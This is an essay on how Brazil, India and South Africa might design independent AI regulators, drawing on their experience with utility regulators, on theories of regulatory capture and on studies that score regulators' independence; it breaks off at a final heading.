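# Designing AI regulators in middle-income democracies where agency independence is weak

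## What an independent regulator is and why utility regulators are a guide for AI

An independent regulator is a public body that makes and enforces rules for a sector and whose decisions ministers cannot lawfully dictate. Electricity commissions and telecoms authorities are the usual examples. A minister may still choose the regulator's head, and parliament can rewrite the law under which it works.

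Brazil, India and South Africa, which the World Bank classifies as middle-income, set up regulators of this kind in the 1990s, when they privatised or opened state-run industries. As of December 2026, all three are still working out who should oversee AI. Their experience with electricity and telephones is their best evidence of how an AI regulator would fare under their own politicians. It is an imperfect guide because AI differs from electricity in ways that affect why a government would want an independent regulator.

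### Independence on paper and in practice

Formal independence is the protection the law gives a regulator, such as fixed terms for its leaders and its own budget. Actual independence is how far the regulator makes decisions without yielding to ministers or companies.

Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, set out how to assess formal and actual independence. Formal independence depends on the statute's rules for the agency head's term, including how long it is, who can end it early and whether the same minister can renew it. A head who hopes for a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it. Formal independence also depends on whether anyone can overturn the agency's decisions, whether its money comes from the government or from fees on companies, and whether it sets its own pay. Actual independence is harder to assess. Its indicators are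 how often people move between the agency and the ministry or the industry, how partisan the nominations are, and who really shapes the budget.

A regulator can have more or less independence in practice than it has in law. Gilardi and Maggetti found that Germany's financial regulator seemed freer in practice than on paper, while the Dutch telecoms regulator had strong legal protection but little actual freedom. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, suggest one reason. In Commonwealth countries, the people who draft statutes typically give ministers broad powers that they do not expect ministers to use regularly, so regulators are more independent than the law suggests. Elsewhere, politicians may ignore rules that bind them. India and South Africa both have a British drafting tradition, but these broad powers are harmless only where ministers habitually leave them unused.

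### What an AI regulator would do

Suppose a bank uses software to decide who gets a loan. The law might require only that systems with serious effects on people be properly tested for discrimination. Someone then has to write detailed rules on which tests to run, on what data and how often, and what records to keep. Someone also has to classify systems by risk, deciding, for example, that loan scoring is a high-risk AI system (one subject to strict duties because of how it is used) while a chatbot that gives out branch opening hours is not. The regulator inspects by demanding documents and perhaps running its own tests. If the software wrongly rejects thousands of applicants, the regulator investigates whether the bank, the vendor or the developer of the underlying model was at fault. Then it imposes a penalty or orders the bank to switch the system off.

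Hanretty and Koop describe independent agencies as making rules, scrutinising economic behaviour and punishing breaches. Regulating AI involves the same work, but bodies rarely have the legal power to do it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines provisions on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can serve many different uses, in places that host no developer of the most advanced models. Only 22 percent of those provisions were in binding law, and almost every body responsible for evaluating models lacked the power to act on what it found. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern across AI policy more broadly. Where countries of the Global South had a framework covering a policy area, it was non-binding in 78 percent of cases, against 42 percent in the Global North.

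*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) suggests how far AI regulators still have to go. Its criteria for an oversight body include legal authority to investigate, fine and set standards, ring-fenced long-term funding, and a plan for recruiting and keeping experts. The utility regulators of the 1990s at least had statutory backing from the start.

### The promise not to force prices down

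Governments gave up power to utility regulators mostly because investors would not otherwise have trusted governments with their money. Economists call this the commitment problem.

Suppose a company is considering building a power line that will need 12 million a year in revenue: 2 million to run it and 10 million to repay the people who financed it. Before construction, the government promises the 12 million. Once the line is built, it cannot be moved and is worth little as scrap, so the owner will keep running it as long as revenue exceeds 2 million. A government facing an election can therefore please voters by cutting prices until revenue falls to 3 million. The line keeps running, but the investors receive 9 million a year less than promised. Investors who expect this will not build the line, or will demand a very high return for the risk.

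Spiller (1992), in *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization*, calls this "administrative expropriation" because the price order has much the same effect as seizing the company. The amount at stake is the difference between the cost of replacing the assets and their value in their best alternative use, which for a power line is nearly the full replacement cost. Utilities also sell mostly to domestic households, so cheaper power wins votes. One of Spiller's cases is the private electricity company in La Paz, Bolivia, whose licence was due to expire in 1990. Talks on a new licence should have begun in 1984, and from that year on the company essentially stopped investing. It still had no new licence by 1990, and when the mayor granted one in 1991, the city council immediately revoked it.

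Creating an independent regulator is one way for a government to commit to keeping its word on prices, because it takes the decision away from the people who would gain by breaking that word. Spiller was wary of this approach because an agency with a vague mandate can bankrupt a company even against the government's wishes, so its discretion needs limits. Courts that uphold contracts can partly serve the same purpose, as can detailed licences that a government cannot change alone. In *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, Levy and Spiller (1994) compared telecoms in five countries to see how political institutions raised or lowered the risk of expropriation.

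### How Brazil, India and South Africa got their regulators

Brazil fits the theory best. Investors there had lived through debt moratoriums, confiscated savings, price freezes and the use of utility tariffs to hold down inflation. *Credibility and the design of regulatory agencies in Brazil* (Mueller and Pereira, 2002) treats this history as the main reason for the agencies. From 1994 to 1998 the state sold almost 170 companies for close to US$83 billion, according to *Brazilian Regulatory Agencies* (Goldstein and Pires, 2002). The telecoms regulator Anatel and the electricity regulator Aneel opened in late 1997, and the petroleum regulator ANP followed in January 1998. By 2000 there were six federal agencies, including ones for health plans and for food and drugs.

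Mueller and Pereira argued that the government was deliberately limiting its own power over the agencies. The more control the president kept over an agency, the less believable the promise to investors became, but giving up control let the agency pursue aims that were not his. They also noticed that the agencies had nearly identical designs, although the industries they regulated had little in common. They attributed this to inexperience and expected the designs to become less alike over time.

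In India, the push for independent regulators came partly from outside the country. *Regulating Through the Back Door* (Dubash, 2012) traces the electricity regulators to a 1993 World Bank policy that required borrowing countries to set up regulatory processes free of day-to-day government interference. Five Indian states began talks with the Bank, but only Orissa (now Odisha) completed them. National laws of 1998 and 2003 then spread the model. According to an Indian consultant involved in Orissa, many officials saw the regulator as a hurdle imposed by the lenders, or as an easy way to look serious about reform. The new commission soon kept tariff rises moderate, arguing that the public should not pay for past mismanagement. That view was defensible, but the lenders and domestic reformers had expected a different outcome. India's Planning Commission did not begin discussing how to design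 such regulators until 2006.

South Africa is an exception because the state remained a major owner of utilities. Parliament of South Africa (1995) passed an act on the funding and accountability of a National Electricity Regulator, but Eskom, the dominant power company, stayed in public ownership. The regulator therefore served less to reassure private buyers than to separate the state's role as owner from its duty to consumers. In telecoms, the government sold 30 percent of the phone company Telkom and gave the company a five-year monopoly. Horwitz and Currie (2007), in *Another instance where privatization trumped liberalization*, judge that the government "largely sabotaged" the new telecoms regulator. In July 2000 that regulator merged with the broadcasting regulator to form the Independent Communications Authority of South Africa (ICASA, *Our Mandate*).

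Disappointment was common well beyond these three. In *Handbook for Evaluating Infrastructure Regulatory Systems*, Brown, Stern and colleagues (2006) counted more than 200 new infrastructure regulators worldwide in 15 years and found considerable evidence that they had often let down both investors and consumers. This record is useful to anyone designing an AI regulator because its many failures help show which parts of a regulator are likely to fail.

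### Where the comparison with AI holds

An AI developer knows more about its model than any regulator does, just as a phone company knows more about its costs. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that even in the European Union, gaps in money and expertise threaten the writing and enforcement of rules. Germany's draft law proposed 100 full-time posts for its national AI body. India's telecoms regulator, TRAI, has about 300 employees and spends about 2 billion rupees a year, according to Jaitly and Shah (2026) in *Regulation in India*. TRAI oversees one industry, while an AI regulator may have to deal with banks, hospitals, employers and police forces.

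The companies are also few and powerful. Goldstein and Pires point out that Brazil's agencies repeatedly dealt with a small number of firms, which raises the risk of industry capture, where a regulator serves the companies it oversees at the public's expense. The top of the AI market has a similar structure. Vipra and Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, where one supplier can serve a market more cheaply than several, though they expected fierce competition among models behind the frontier. Even without a monopoly, a regulator will have trouble if a handful of companies can outbid it for good engineers.

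### Where it fails

A utility regulator sets a tariff, a public number that outsiders can check against costs. If a minister pressures the regulator, the tariff changes. An AI regulator has no tariff to set and mostly produces guidance, classifications and decisions about whom to investigate, so political pressure might show up only as a failure to open an inquiry.

An electricity company cannot operate without a licence, so its regulator knows exactly which companies it regulates and can threaten to shut them down. Many AI systems go into use without anyone's permission, so a regulator has to find them before it can oversee them.

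A country without a frontier developer must also govern models built elsewhere "by companies it cannot license or tax", as Schwab and colleagues put it. It can regulate a local bank or hospital that uses a model much more easily than the company that trained it. Schwab and colleagues also report a dispute over how much a strict country can achieve. Some argue that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork. Others argue that the EU's safety measures for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, which makes separate national versions expensive.

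The government's interests are also more mixed. It uses AI in its offices and wants AI investment, computing power and skills. Schwab and colleagues observe that for many governments, getting a share of the benefits is the more pressing concern. In *Economic Regulation of the Telecommunications Sector in South Africa 2009-2014*, Hawthorne finds that the telecoms regulator, ICASA, is insufficiently independent of a government that part-owns the companies it regulates. ICASA's successes came where the interests of state-owned enterprises coincided with those of consumers. An AI regulator might likewise oversee a private lender well and the welfare ministry's fraud-detection system badly.

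The most important difference, I think one has to conclude from Spiller's own argument, is the missing investor.

He argued that the safeguards were necessary because a utility's assets can't be moved and its customers are local voters. He thought most other sectors didn't need them, because their assets have other uses or their customers are abroad. A trained model is very different from a power line, because its owner can run it in another country and sell it worldwide. Data centres are a partial exception, because the servers can move but the building and the grid connection can't. The buyers of Brazil's phone companies had good reason to want an independent Anatel, but a foreign AI company has much less reason to insist on an independent AI regulator and might prefer a friendly ministry.

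European data support the same conclusion. Gilardi and Maggetti report that regulators in energy, telecoms and finance have more formal independence than those in food safety and environmental protection, and they attribute much of the gap to the need to reassure investors. An AI regulator that protects people from unsafe or discriminatory systems looks more like a food safety agency. Political incentives also differ. A minister gains votes by forcing the electricity company to keep prices low, but with AI it may be easier to gain by going easy on a company that promises investment, or on the minister's own department. Utility experience is therefore a better guide to building an AI regulator than to persuading a government not to interfere with it. Demand for the regulator's independence would have to come from groups other than investors, perhaps courts, rights groups or the local businesses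 that buy AI systems.

### What a weak civil-service tradition means

Where the civil-service tradition is weak, politicians give posts to supporters. Pay is low, or is good for routine jobs and poor for specialist ones. Staff leave quickly and take what they have learned with them. An official who refuses an improper order can expect to be transferred somewhere unpleasant, with little recourse. A fixed term may protect the head of a regulator from these problems, but it doesn't protect the inspectors who write its reports.

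Goldstein and Pires note that civil servants in developing countries often earn little in absolute terms and always less than the staff of the companies they regulate, which makes bribes more tempting. Their remedy, recruiting on merit and paying competitively, is "rather simple" to state. Jaitly and Shah add that India lacks the general laws that govern how all state agencies behave in countries with mature administrations. The statute that creates each Indian regulator therefore has to supply the checks itself, and where it doesn't, the regulator falls back on old administrative habits.

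The three countries are not equally weak, however, and parts of the Indian and Brazilian states are not weak. India has the Indian Administrative Service, whose officers enter mainly through a highly competitive national examination, and Brazil has elite federal careers with competitive entry. South Africa has no comparable corps, and Horwitz and Currie describe the governing party's leaders as reluctant to trust institutions outside their immediate control.

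Elite officials bring ability and job security to a new regulator, but they can also bring the ministry's influence. Anatel's first head had been executive secretary of the telecommunications ministry and chairman of Telebrás, the state phone company. Aneel's first head had run the government department for water and electricity. Both presumably knew their industries far better than an outsider would have. But an official who has spent a career in a ministry, and may hope to return, knows what the minister wants without being told.

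## How companies and governments capture a regulator

Companies can't usually count on the loyalties that a former ministry official brings to a regulator, so they have to win influence from outside. They can shape the law that creates the regulator, control the information it receives, offer its staff jobs, win them over to the industry's way of thinking, or pay them. Success leads to industry capture. In political capture, the regulator serves the short-term or private interests of ministers or presidents. Both kinds can occur together, as they did in South Africa.

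### Why a small industry can beat a large public

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run for its benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out, but most later work on the subject starts from his paper. His explanation is that consumers have less reason than the industry to pay attention. By his figures, quotas on imported oil cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 a head. Hardly anyone will study oil policy or switch parties over $25, but the oil companies that shared the gains had good reason to fight for the quotas.

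An industry offers politicians votes and resources, such as campaign money or jobs for party workers. In return, Stigler thought, it would usually rather have barriers against new competitors than a subsidy, which newcomers would share. It may also ask the state to restrict a rival product. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the railways.

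The best time to win such favours may be before the regulator exists. *What Anti-Corruption Policy Can Learn from Theories of Sector Regulation* (Estache and Wren-Lewis, 2010) distinguishes influence over the design of a law from influence over how officials apply it. If a company gets its product exempted in the statute, inspectors have no rules to enforce against that product. The paper cites research on mobile-phone markets in which capture made regulation less likely in the places where it would have lowered prices.

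When companies get powers removed from a bill before it passes, the regulator's own files will contain no evidence of it, because the regulator never had those powers. The evidence is in successive drafts of the bill, compared with companies' submissions and records of who met whom. An exemption that was added late and in a company's wording needs explaining. Brazil, India and South Africa are still deciding who should oversee AI, so for them this is the most urgent form of capture to watch.

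### The regulator who keeps quiet

Stigler mostly treated the state as a seller of favours. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988, final version 1991), Laffont and Tirole split it into a legislature and an agency. The legislature wants good policy but knows little about the industry, so it depends on reports from the agency, which has the time and expertise to investigate. Laffont and Tirole admit that a public-spirited legislature is an oversimplification, but the assumption lets them isolate what goes wrong inside the agency.

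In the model, a utility has either low or high costs, and at first only the utility knows which. The agency sometimes finds proof, which it can hide but not forge, so an agency that discovers low costs must either report them or pretend it found nothing. If the legislature doesn't learn the utility's costs, it has to offer terms that even a high-cost utility could accept, and a low-cost utility keeps the difference.

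Suppose a company gains 10 million if the agency keeps quiet about its low costs. The company would pay up to that amount for silence, but some of the value gets lost because illegal payments have to be hidden and officials value favors such as dinners less than cash. If the agency gets only 40 percent of the value of what the company spends, it can gain at most 4 million from silence. The legislature can therefore keep the agency honest by paying it a reward of 4 million for reporting low costs.

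Rewarding truthful reports is expensive, and Laffont and Tirole conclude that the legislature should also reduce what the company gains by hiding information. It can do this by paying the company something closer to its actual costs, but the company then has less reason to become efficient. The threat of capture therefore costs the public money even if nobody takes a bribe.

They also found that a group has more power when it wants the legislature to stay uninformed than when it wants the facts known. For example, an AI developer whose hiring system fails a discrimination test only needs the regulator to call the results inconclusive, not to declare the system fair.

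A regulator can be captured even if it is honest. If it cannot run its own tests, it depends on the company for data, access to its systems and engineers to explain them. In exchange for this help, the company gets to decide which problems the regulator hears about. An independent retest is the obvious way to find the problems the company has withheld. Estache and Wren-Lewis describe a related safeguard, in which two inspectors who cannot collude examine the same company. If both find a problem, each expects the other to report it, so the company gains nothing by buying the silence of one.

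### The next job

Laffont and Tirole thought hopes of future employment far more common than bribes. A simple calculation suggests why.

Suppose an official earns 30,000 a month, and a company she regulates could offer her a job at 90,000 a month for five years. Her chance of getting the job is 10 percent if she is strict and 30 percent if she is lenient. Leniency therefore raises her expected earnings by 0.2 × 60,000 × 60 = 720,000, which is two years of her current salary. The company pays nothing until it hires her, and then it gets an employee who knows the regulator.

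Three safeguards can reduce what an official gains by being lenient with a company that might later hire her. The first is a cooling-off period before she can join the company. If she has to wait 12 months, earning her old salary elsewhere, and the opportunity still ends five years after she leaves the regulator, she can earn the company's salary for four years instead of five. The second is detection. If there is a 10 percent chance that someone exposes her, and exposure rules out the company job, leniency gives her a 27 percent chance of getting the job instead of 30. Exposure might also cost her 40 months' salary through dismissal and a lost pension. The third is higher pay at the regulator. In this example, doubling her salary halves the gap between it and the company's.

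| Safeguard | Calculation | Value of leniency to the official |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 × 60,000 × 60 | 720,000 |
| 12-month cooling-off period | 0.2 × 60,000 × 48 | 576,000 |
| 10 percent chance of exposure | 0.17 × 60,000 × 60 − 0.1 × 1,200,000 | 492,000 |
| Pay doubled to 60,000 | 0.2 × 30,000 × 60 | 360,000 |
| All three | 0.17 × 30,000 × 48 − 0.1 × 2,400,000 | 4,800 |

Together the measures almost remove the temptation, but no single one comes close. Higher pay both narrows the gap and gives the official more to lose. It is also the expensive measure, since doubling the pay of 100 such officials would cost 36 million a year. The figures are invented and leave out conscience, which presumably keeps many officials honest whatever they are offered.

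A company can reward a friendly regulator with a later job without the two ever discussing it. De Chiara and Schwarz, in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, argue that companies may prefer jobs to bribes because hiring is visible to everyone. Each time a company hires a friendly former regulator, the remaining staff learn that it rewards friends. Where such hiring is an industry norm, officials can expect the reward without an agreement, and investigators looking for a corrupt deal will find none. Brezis (2017), in *Legal Conflicts of Interest of the Revolving Door*, argues that conflicts of interest from these job moves can be lawful and still distort the economy.

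De Chiara and Schwarz find that deciding whether officials may join companies they regulate based on what they reported is usually more efficient than a blanket ban. For instance, officials might be allowed to join a company only if they had ruled against it. To test whether the prospect of a job makes officials more lenient, researchers could compare those who later joined the industry with colleagues who handled similar cases and stayed. People also move from companies to regulators, as U4 (2014), an anti-corruption research centre, notes. In that case, the reward may have come before the public job began.

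### Bribes, threats and a shared outlook

Bribery is the simplest channel to describe but among the hardest to measure. A company gives an official cash or favours, and the official approves a price, ignores a breach or loses a file. Surveys of perceived corruption are a poor guide because the most damaging kinds may go unnoticed. Missing money can be better evidence. At the end of the 1970s, Liberia earned more than $24 million a year from registering foreign ships, as Estache and Wren-Lewis recount. Within two years of Samuel Doe's coup, that revenue had fallen to a third of its earlier level. A US State Department investigation suggested that shippers had to pay in cash and that the finance minister personally collected it at the harbour.

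Companies can influence regulators with threats as well as payments. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review of the theory and evidence, covers coercive pressure alongside revolving doors and lobbying through information. A company might threaten to sue an official personally or to campaign against her in the press. Laffont and Tirole mention a gentler version, in which the industry refrains from criticising an agency whose officials want to avoid conflict. A lack of complaints from the companies a regulator oversees may therefore reflect this kind of bargain rather than good regulation.

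Shared outlook is harder to identify because nobody has to give anything that looks like a payment. Regulators and company engineers may come from the same universities, go to the same conferences and admire the same people. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, James Kwak calls this "cultural capture". People at the company offer regulators esteem and companionship, and the regulators come to see the industry's problems as the ones that matter. Signs of this would include questions that regulators fail to ask, or officials who dismiss an argument from a consumer group but accept it from an engineer.

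Some contact between companies and regulators is useful. *Regulatory Capture and Quality* (Tai) models a company that can shift a regulator's preferences partly by producing information that improves policy. Cutting off all influence could therefore make the regulator more independent but less informed. This is a serious drawback for AI regulation because so much of the expertise is inside the companies.

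### Pressure from ministers

Ministers have less need than companies to persuade a regulator. *Independence after Delegation?*, a study of ten Brazilian federal agencies from 1997 to 2008, identifies an agency's directors, budget and procedures as the means of political control. A president can offer reappointment and money or threaten to withhold them, and often wants a popular decision in return. Brazilian governments set electricity prices for decades, so voters may still blame the president for a rise after privatisation. The president may also want low tariffs to hold down inflation. Warning signs would include directorships left empty, a budget cut soon after an unwelcome ruling, and price decisions that follow the election calendar.

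South Africa has had the most serious recent case of the three countries. A judicial commission led by Raymond Zondo began hearings in 2018 and published its findings in 2022. It examined "state capture", in which private interests gain control of public bodies and use them for their own profit. Much of the evidence concerned the Gupta family, businessmen close to President Jacob Zuma, and their dealings with state companies such as Eskom.

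South Africa's tax agency, SARS, had a strong reputation for competence. Before President Jacob Zuma appointed Tom Moyane to run it in 2014, he met repeatedly with staff of the consultancy Bain & Company to discuss plans for the agency. Moyane then hired Bain, and the restructuring that followed broke up units that investigated serious tax evasion. The Zondo commission on state capture found that Zuma, Moyane and Bain had colluded. Bain has admitted making mistakes but denies acting illegally.

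Controlling one appointment made it unnecessary to bribe thousands of tax inspectors. Estache and Wren-Lewis call this indirect capture, in which an interest group influences an agency through someone with power over it. This makes political capture hard to distinguish from industry capture, since a minister who pressures an agency may be acting for a company.

### Why protection from ministers can help companies

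Putting the regulator out of politicians' reach, the natural response to what happened at the South African Revenue Service (SARS), closes one route for companies but also removes a check on the others. A minister who can order an audit or refuse to reappoint a lax regulator can use those powers to threaten an honest regulator, but also to restrain a captured one. Without the minister's oversight, most of the people who visit the regulator each week will work for the companies. Parliament, courts and journalists can question the regulator instead, but only if they are strong enough.

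In *Regulation of Utilities in Developing Countries*, Wren-Lewis (2010) used data on 153 electricity distributors in 18 Latin American countries and found that creating an independent regulator may raise efficiency where the regulator is well governed and lower it where governance is weak. Efficiency also tended to be lower where the regulator was older. This recalls a prediction by Richard Olney, an American railway lawyer, who told a client in 1892 that an ageing commission would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". But the age effect could have more ordinary causes, such as reforms that made the easiest savings first.

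A utility regulator that favours industry can be useful because it reassures investors who fear forced price cuts. Estache and Wren-Lewis cite a model in which capture improves efficiency for this reason. AI developers need that reassurance much less, so a regulator that favoured them would harm the public and give it little in return.

Poorer states have fewer good options for preventing capture. The economist Jean-Jacques Laffont's *Regulation and Development* gives corruption and weak enforcement a central place. In a joint chapter, Wren-Lewis and Antonio Estache sort the difficulties Laffont studied into limited capacity, limited accountability, limited commitment and limited ability to raise tax revenue. Each weakens a standard remedy for capture. In the Laffont and Tirole model, weak policing means more of each bribe reaches the official, so the honest regulator's reward has to rise.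 If 70 percent gets through instead of 40, the reward in the earlier example goes from 4 million to 7 million. But the treasury has less to spend, and the law may not allow the payment. In a 2002 survey of African utility regulators, a third had to use government pay scales and two-thirds needed government approval for their budgets.

Splitting the work between two agencies is also difficult, because it needs two sets of scarce experts. Estache and Wren-Lewis report that Laffont and Mathieu Meleu found separation costs the most where it would most reduce capture. A weaker state may do better to give its regulator fewer decisions that others would pay to influence.

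### Proving it, and what AI companies have done

People allege capture much more often than they prove it. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) reserve the word for cases where an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone alleging capture should give an account of the public interest that others could disprove, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry deliberately did enough to plausibly explain much of that shift. Showing that a policy benefits the industry isn't enough, because mistakes and sensible rules can benefit it too.

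This is a high bar, and the authors accept that it will miss some real cases. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest among American cases, since, as Stigler complained, it had not let in a single new major airline since 1938, but they doubt that even it qualifies. They also distinguish weak capture, where regulation still does more good than harm, from strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new regulator. Capture looks limited in most of the book's cases, which are mainly American, and where it is limited, repairing the regulator is better than abolishing it.

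Research on AI companies mostly documents attempts at influence. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy and 10 mentioned influence over academics. Seven raised a form of cultural capture in which officials defer to the industry's status. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce weak rules or none, whereas Stigler's theory would predict rules that shut out competitors. These were informed opinions, and the interviews could not measure how far the companies' influence changed policy.

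In August 2025, investors and executives including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a US campaign group with more than $100 million to spend on elections. The advocacy group Corporate Europe Observatory reported in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that 55 percent of the 143 members of the European committee drafting AI standards came from companies or consultancies. The EU AI Act relies on those standards to spell out what its general duties require, so a middle-income country that adopts EU-style rules and borrows the standards could import the companies' influence too. A corporate majority on the committee does not prove that the standards are bad, though, and many of the people who can write them work in the industry.

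Evidence from middle-income countries comes largely from journalists. In 2025 the Brazilian outlet Agência Pública and the Latin American Center for Investigative Journalism led an investigation called *The Invisible Hand of Big Tech* with newsrooms from several countries, including South Africa's *Daily Maverick*. It documented technology companies' efforts to influence lawmakers and officials on rules for social media and other digital issues as well as AI.

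Brazil's AI bill shows how hard it is to prove that lobbying caused a change in legislation. Companies also took part in public hearings on this bill, and the Senate removed social media recommendation systems from the list of high-risk uses before passing it in December 2024. The platforms wanted this change, and one can reasonably argue that the public interest required keeping those systems on the list. But opposition senators objected that the provision would lead to censorship, and their votes might have produced the same change without any corporate lobbying.

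## What studies of utility regulators show about independence

For about 25 years, economists have tried to show that independence improves regulation. They score regulators on their independence, then check whether countries with higher scores have more power stations, more phone lines or fewer renegotiated contracts. They often do, but it is hard to prove that independence is the reason. The scores miss much of what goes on inside an agency, and a country that sets up a good regulator has often changed other things at the same time.

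### How to score a regulator

An independence index scores a regulator on a list of questions. The easiest kind to compile uses only the statute. A researcher gives the agency a point if ministers can't dismiss its directors at will, another if it has its own revenue, and so on, then takes the average.

Correa, Pereira and colleagues (2006) also asked what happened in practice. For their World Bank study, *Regulatory Governance in Infrastructure Industries*, they surveyed 21 Brazilian regulators, six federal and 15 state, between April and June 2005. They put 106 questions to each agency's president or other senior officials, typically in a three-hour interview, and used 83 of the questions in their main index. Answers score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). For example, an agency gets 1 if its directors can lose their posts only for crimes specified in law, 0.5 if a vague charge such as threatening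 the agency's integrity is enough, and 0 if the government can dismiss them for any reason.

The questions fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total. Because the groups differ in size, a question about decision tools counts twice as much as one about accountability.

| Group | Typical subjects | Questions | Weight of each question | Questions about actual practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
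| Autonomy | Dismissal, terms of office, budget, interference | 23 | 1.1% | 6 |
| Decision-making | Written reasons, voting rules, open meetings | 21 | 1.2% | 6 |
| Decision tools | Methods for setting tariffs, legal powers, staff | 13 | 1.9% | 1 |
| Accountability | Appeals, public hearings, oversight by legislators | 26 | 1.0% | 15 |

These weights look arbitrary, and Correa and colleagues admitted that they had no theory for setting them. But the choice of weights made little difference. When they weighted all 83 questions equally, the new scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the old ones.

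The choice of questions mattered much more. The researchers also scored the 21 agencies on another economist's eight-item index for Latin American telecoms regulators, which had a correlation of only 0.35 with their own, longer index. The agency in the state of Mato Grosso got a perfect score on the eight-item index and the second-lowest autonomy score on the longer one. The federal water agency fell from sixth place to twentieth.

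Some of the scoring also depends on whom the researcher distrusts. An agency scores 0 if its director came from the ministry, 0.6 if from a private company in the same industry, and 1 if from a university. Someone more worried about industry capture than political capture might well swap the first two scores.

### How the Brazilian agencies scored

Brazil's federal agencies scored an average of 0.656 and its state agencies 0.539. Anatel, the telecoms regulator, scored highest, at 0.745, but ranked only tenth on autonomy, partly because the government had blocked much of its budget. The agency in Rio Grande do Norte scored lowest, at 0.377. Its directors were receiving salaries but doing no regulatory work.

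Older agencies tended to score higher. The researchers estimated that, other things being equal, each extra year of age added about 0.017 to an agency's score and federal status added 0.164. These estimates are unreliable because the researchers used eight explanatory variables on only 21 agencies.

The answers to individual questions are more informative. Older and younger agencies differed significantly on ten of the 26 accountability questions. Older agencies were more likely, for example, to hold public hearings and to report that consultation had some effect. The two groups differed on only two of the 23 autonomy questions. Older agencies more often said that they controlled their own spending, but they were also more likely to have had money blocked. Agencies seem to have learned to consult the public, but there was little sign that governments interfered less with older agencies.

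### Why a good score can mislead

The survey gives a rough idea of how far formal and actual independence can diverge. Seventeen of the 21 agencies said they were free to decide their own spending. But 13 of the 21 had experienced a spending freeze, which stops an agency from spending money already in its budget, so at least nine of the 17 had too. Thirteen agencies said that a ministry or governor had interfered in their policymaking, formally or informally.

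To get closer to actual independence, Correa and colleagues built a second index from the 28 questions about practice. On this index, the clear gap between federal and state agencies disappeared. The federal agencies' advantage may have existed only on paper, or the gap may have disappeared because the two indexes measure different things. More than half of the practice questions concern accountability, and only one concerns decision tools.

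An index of practice can also overstate the independence of an agency that does very little, because a governor has little reason to interfere with it. Maranhão's agency, the youngest in the survey, ranked thirteenth on the main index but second on the practice index. *Building Regulatory Bodies in the Brazilian States* (Cohon 2013) lists it among the agencies that states created by law but never put into operation, though a former employee disputed part of Cohon's account.

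Agencies also have an interest in their own scores. At a workshop in August 2005, three of them complained about their results, and the researchers let them answer the questionnaire again. Correa and colleagues still used the original answers in their analysis, because the agencies might have answered strategically the second time.

Research on central banks suggests that independence scores based on law are least reliable in poorer countries. Governments make central banks and utility regulators independent for much the same reason, to stop themselves from sacrificing long-term goals for votes. *Regulatory effectiveness* (Cubbin and Stern 2004) summarises a survey of this research. Among rich countries, those whose central banks had more legal independence had lower inflation. In low- and middle-income countries, legal independence explained little or nothing about inflation, but the turnover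 of central bank governors helped explain it. Inflation was higher where governors tended to lose their jobs soon after a change of government.

Cubbin and Stern point out a weakness in this finding. Another study found that turnover among governors mattered only if the sample included countries with high inflation. When those countries were excluded, the legal scores became significant. Governors can also lose their jobs because of high inflation, so turnover may be partly a result of inflation.

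For India and South Africa, a law-based score could instead understate regulators' independence, if Hanretty and Koop are right that Commonwealth statutes make ministers look more powerful than they are in practice. Comparing an Indian regulator's legal score with a Brazilian one's is therefore risky.

### Do independent regulators get better results?

Cubbin and Stern (2006), in *The Impact of Regulatory Governance and Privatization on Electricity Industry Generation Capacity*, followed 28 developing economies from 1980 to 2001. Countries had more generating capacity per person when they had a regulatory law and a better-governed regulator, even after the researchers allowed for privatisation and competition. The advantage kept growing for more than ten years, as regulators gained experience and a reputation. The result held in several checks, including one that added measures of political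 risk.

Other studies from the period reached similar conclusions. Wallsten (2001), in *An Econometric Analysis of Telecom Competition, Privatization, and Regulation in Africa and Latin America*, studied 30 countries from 1984 to 1997. Privatisation brought few benefits alone but more when combined with an independent regulator. Competition helped on its own. In *Renegotiation of Concession Contracts in Latin America* (2003), Guasch, Laffont and Straub examined about 300 water and transport contracts in five countries and found renegotiation less likely where a regulator existed. Andrés, Guasch and Lopez Azumendi (2008), in *Regulatory Governance and Sector Performance*, studied electricity distributors in Latin America. Both state-owned and private distributors performed better where there was a regulator, and better still where the regulator was well governed.

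*Electricity sector reform in developing countries* (2007), however, found no obvious gains from privatisation and regulation on their own, though combining reforms brought some benefits. Competition did seem to improve performance. The study covered 36 developing and transitional countries from 1985 to 2003, and measured capacity, labour productivity and the use of existing power stations. The order of reforms may matter too. *Competition, Regulation and Privatisation of Electricity Generation in Developing Countries* (2004) used data from 25 countries and found that countries tended to have more capacity and generate more electricity if they set up a regulator and introduced competition before privatising.

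These results can be reconciled more easily than it seems, because in several of the studies a regulator did the most good when combined with other reforms, especially privatisation. The theory of commitment predicts roughly this, since a regulator can reassure private investors only where a sector has them. But AI investors need that reassurance much less, so the studies are a weak argument for an independent AI regulator.

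### Would these countries have done better anyway?

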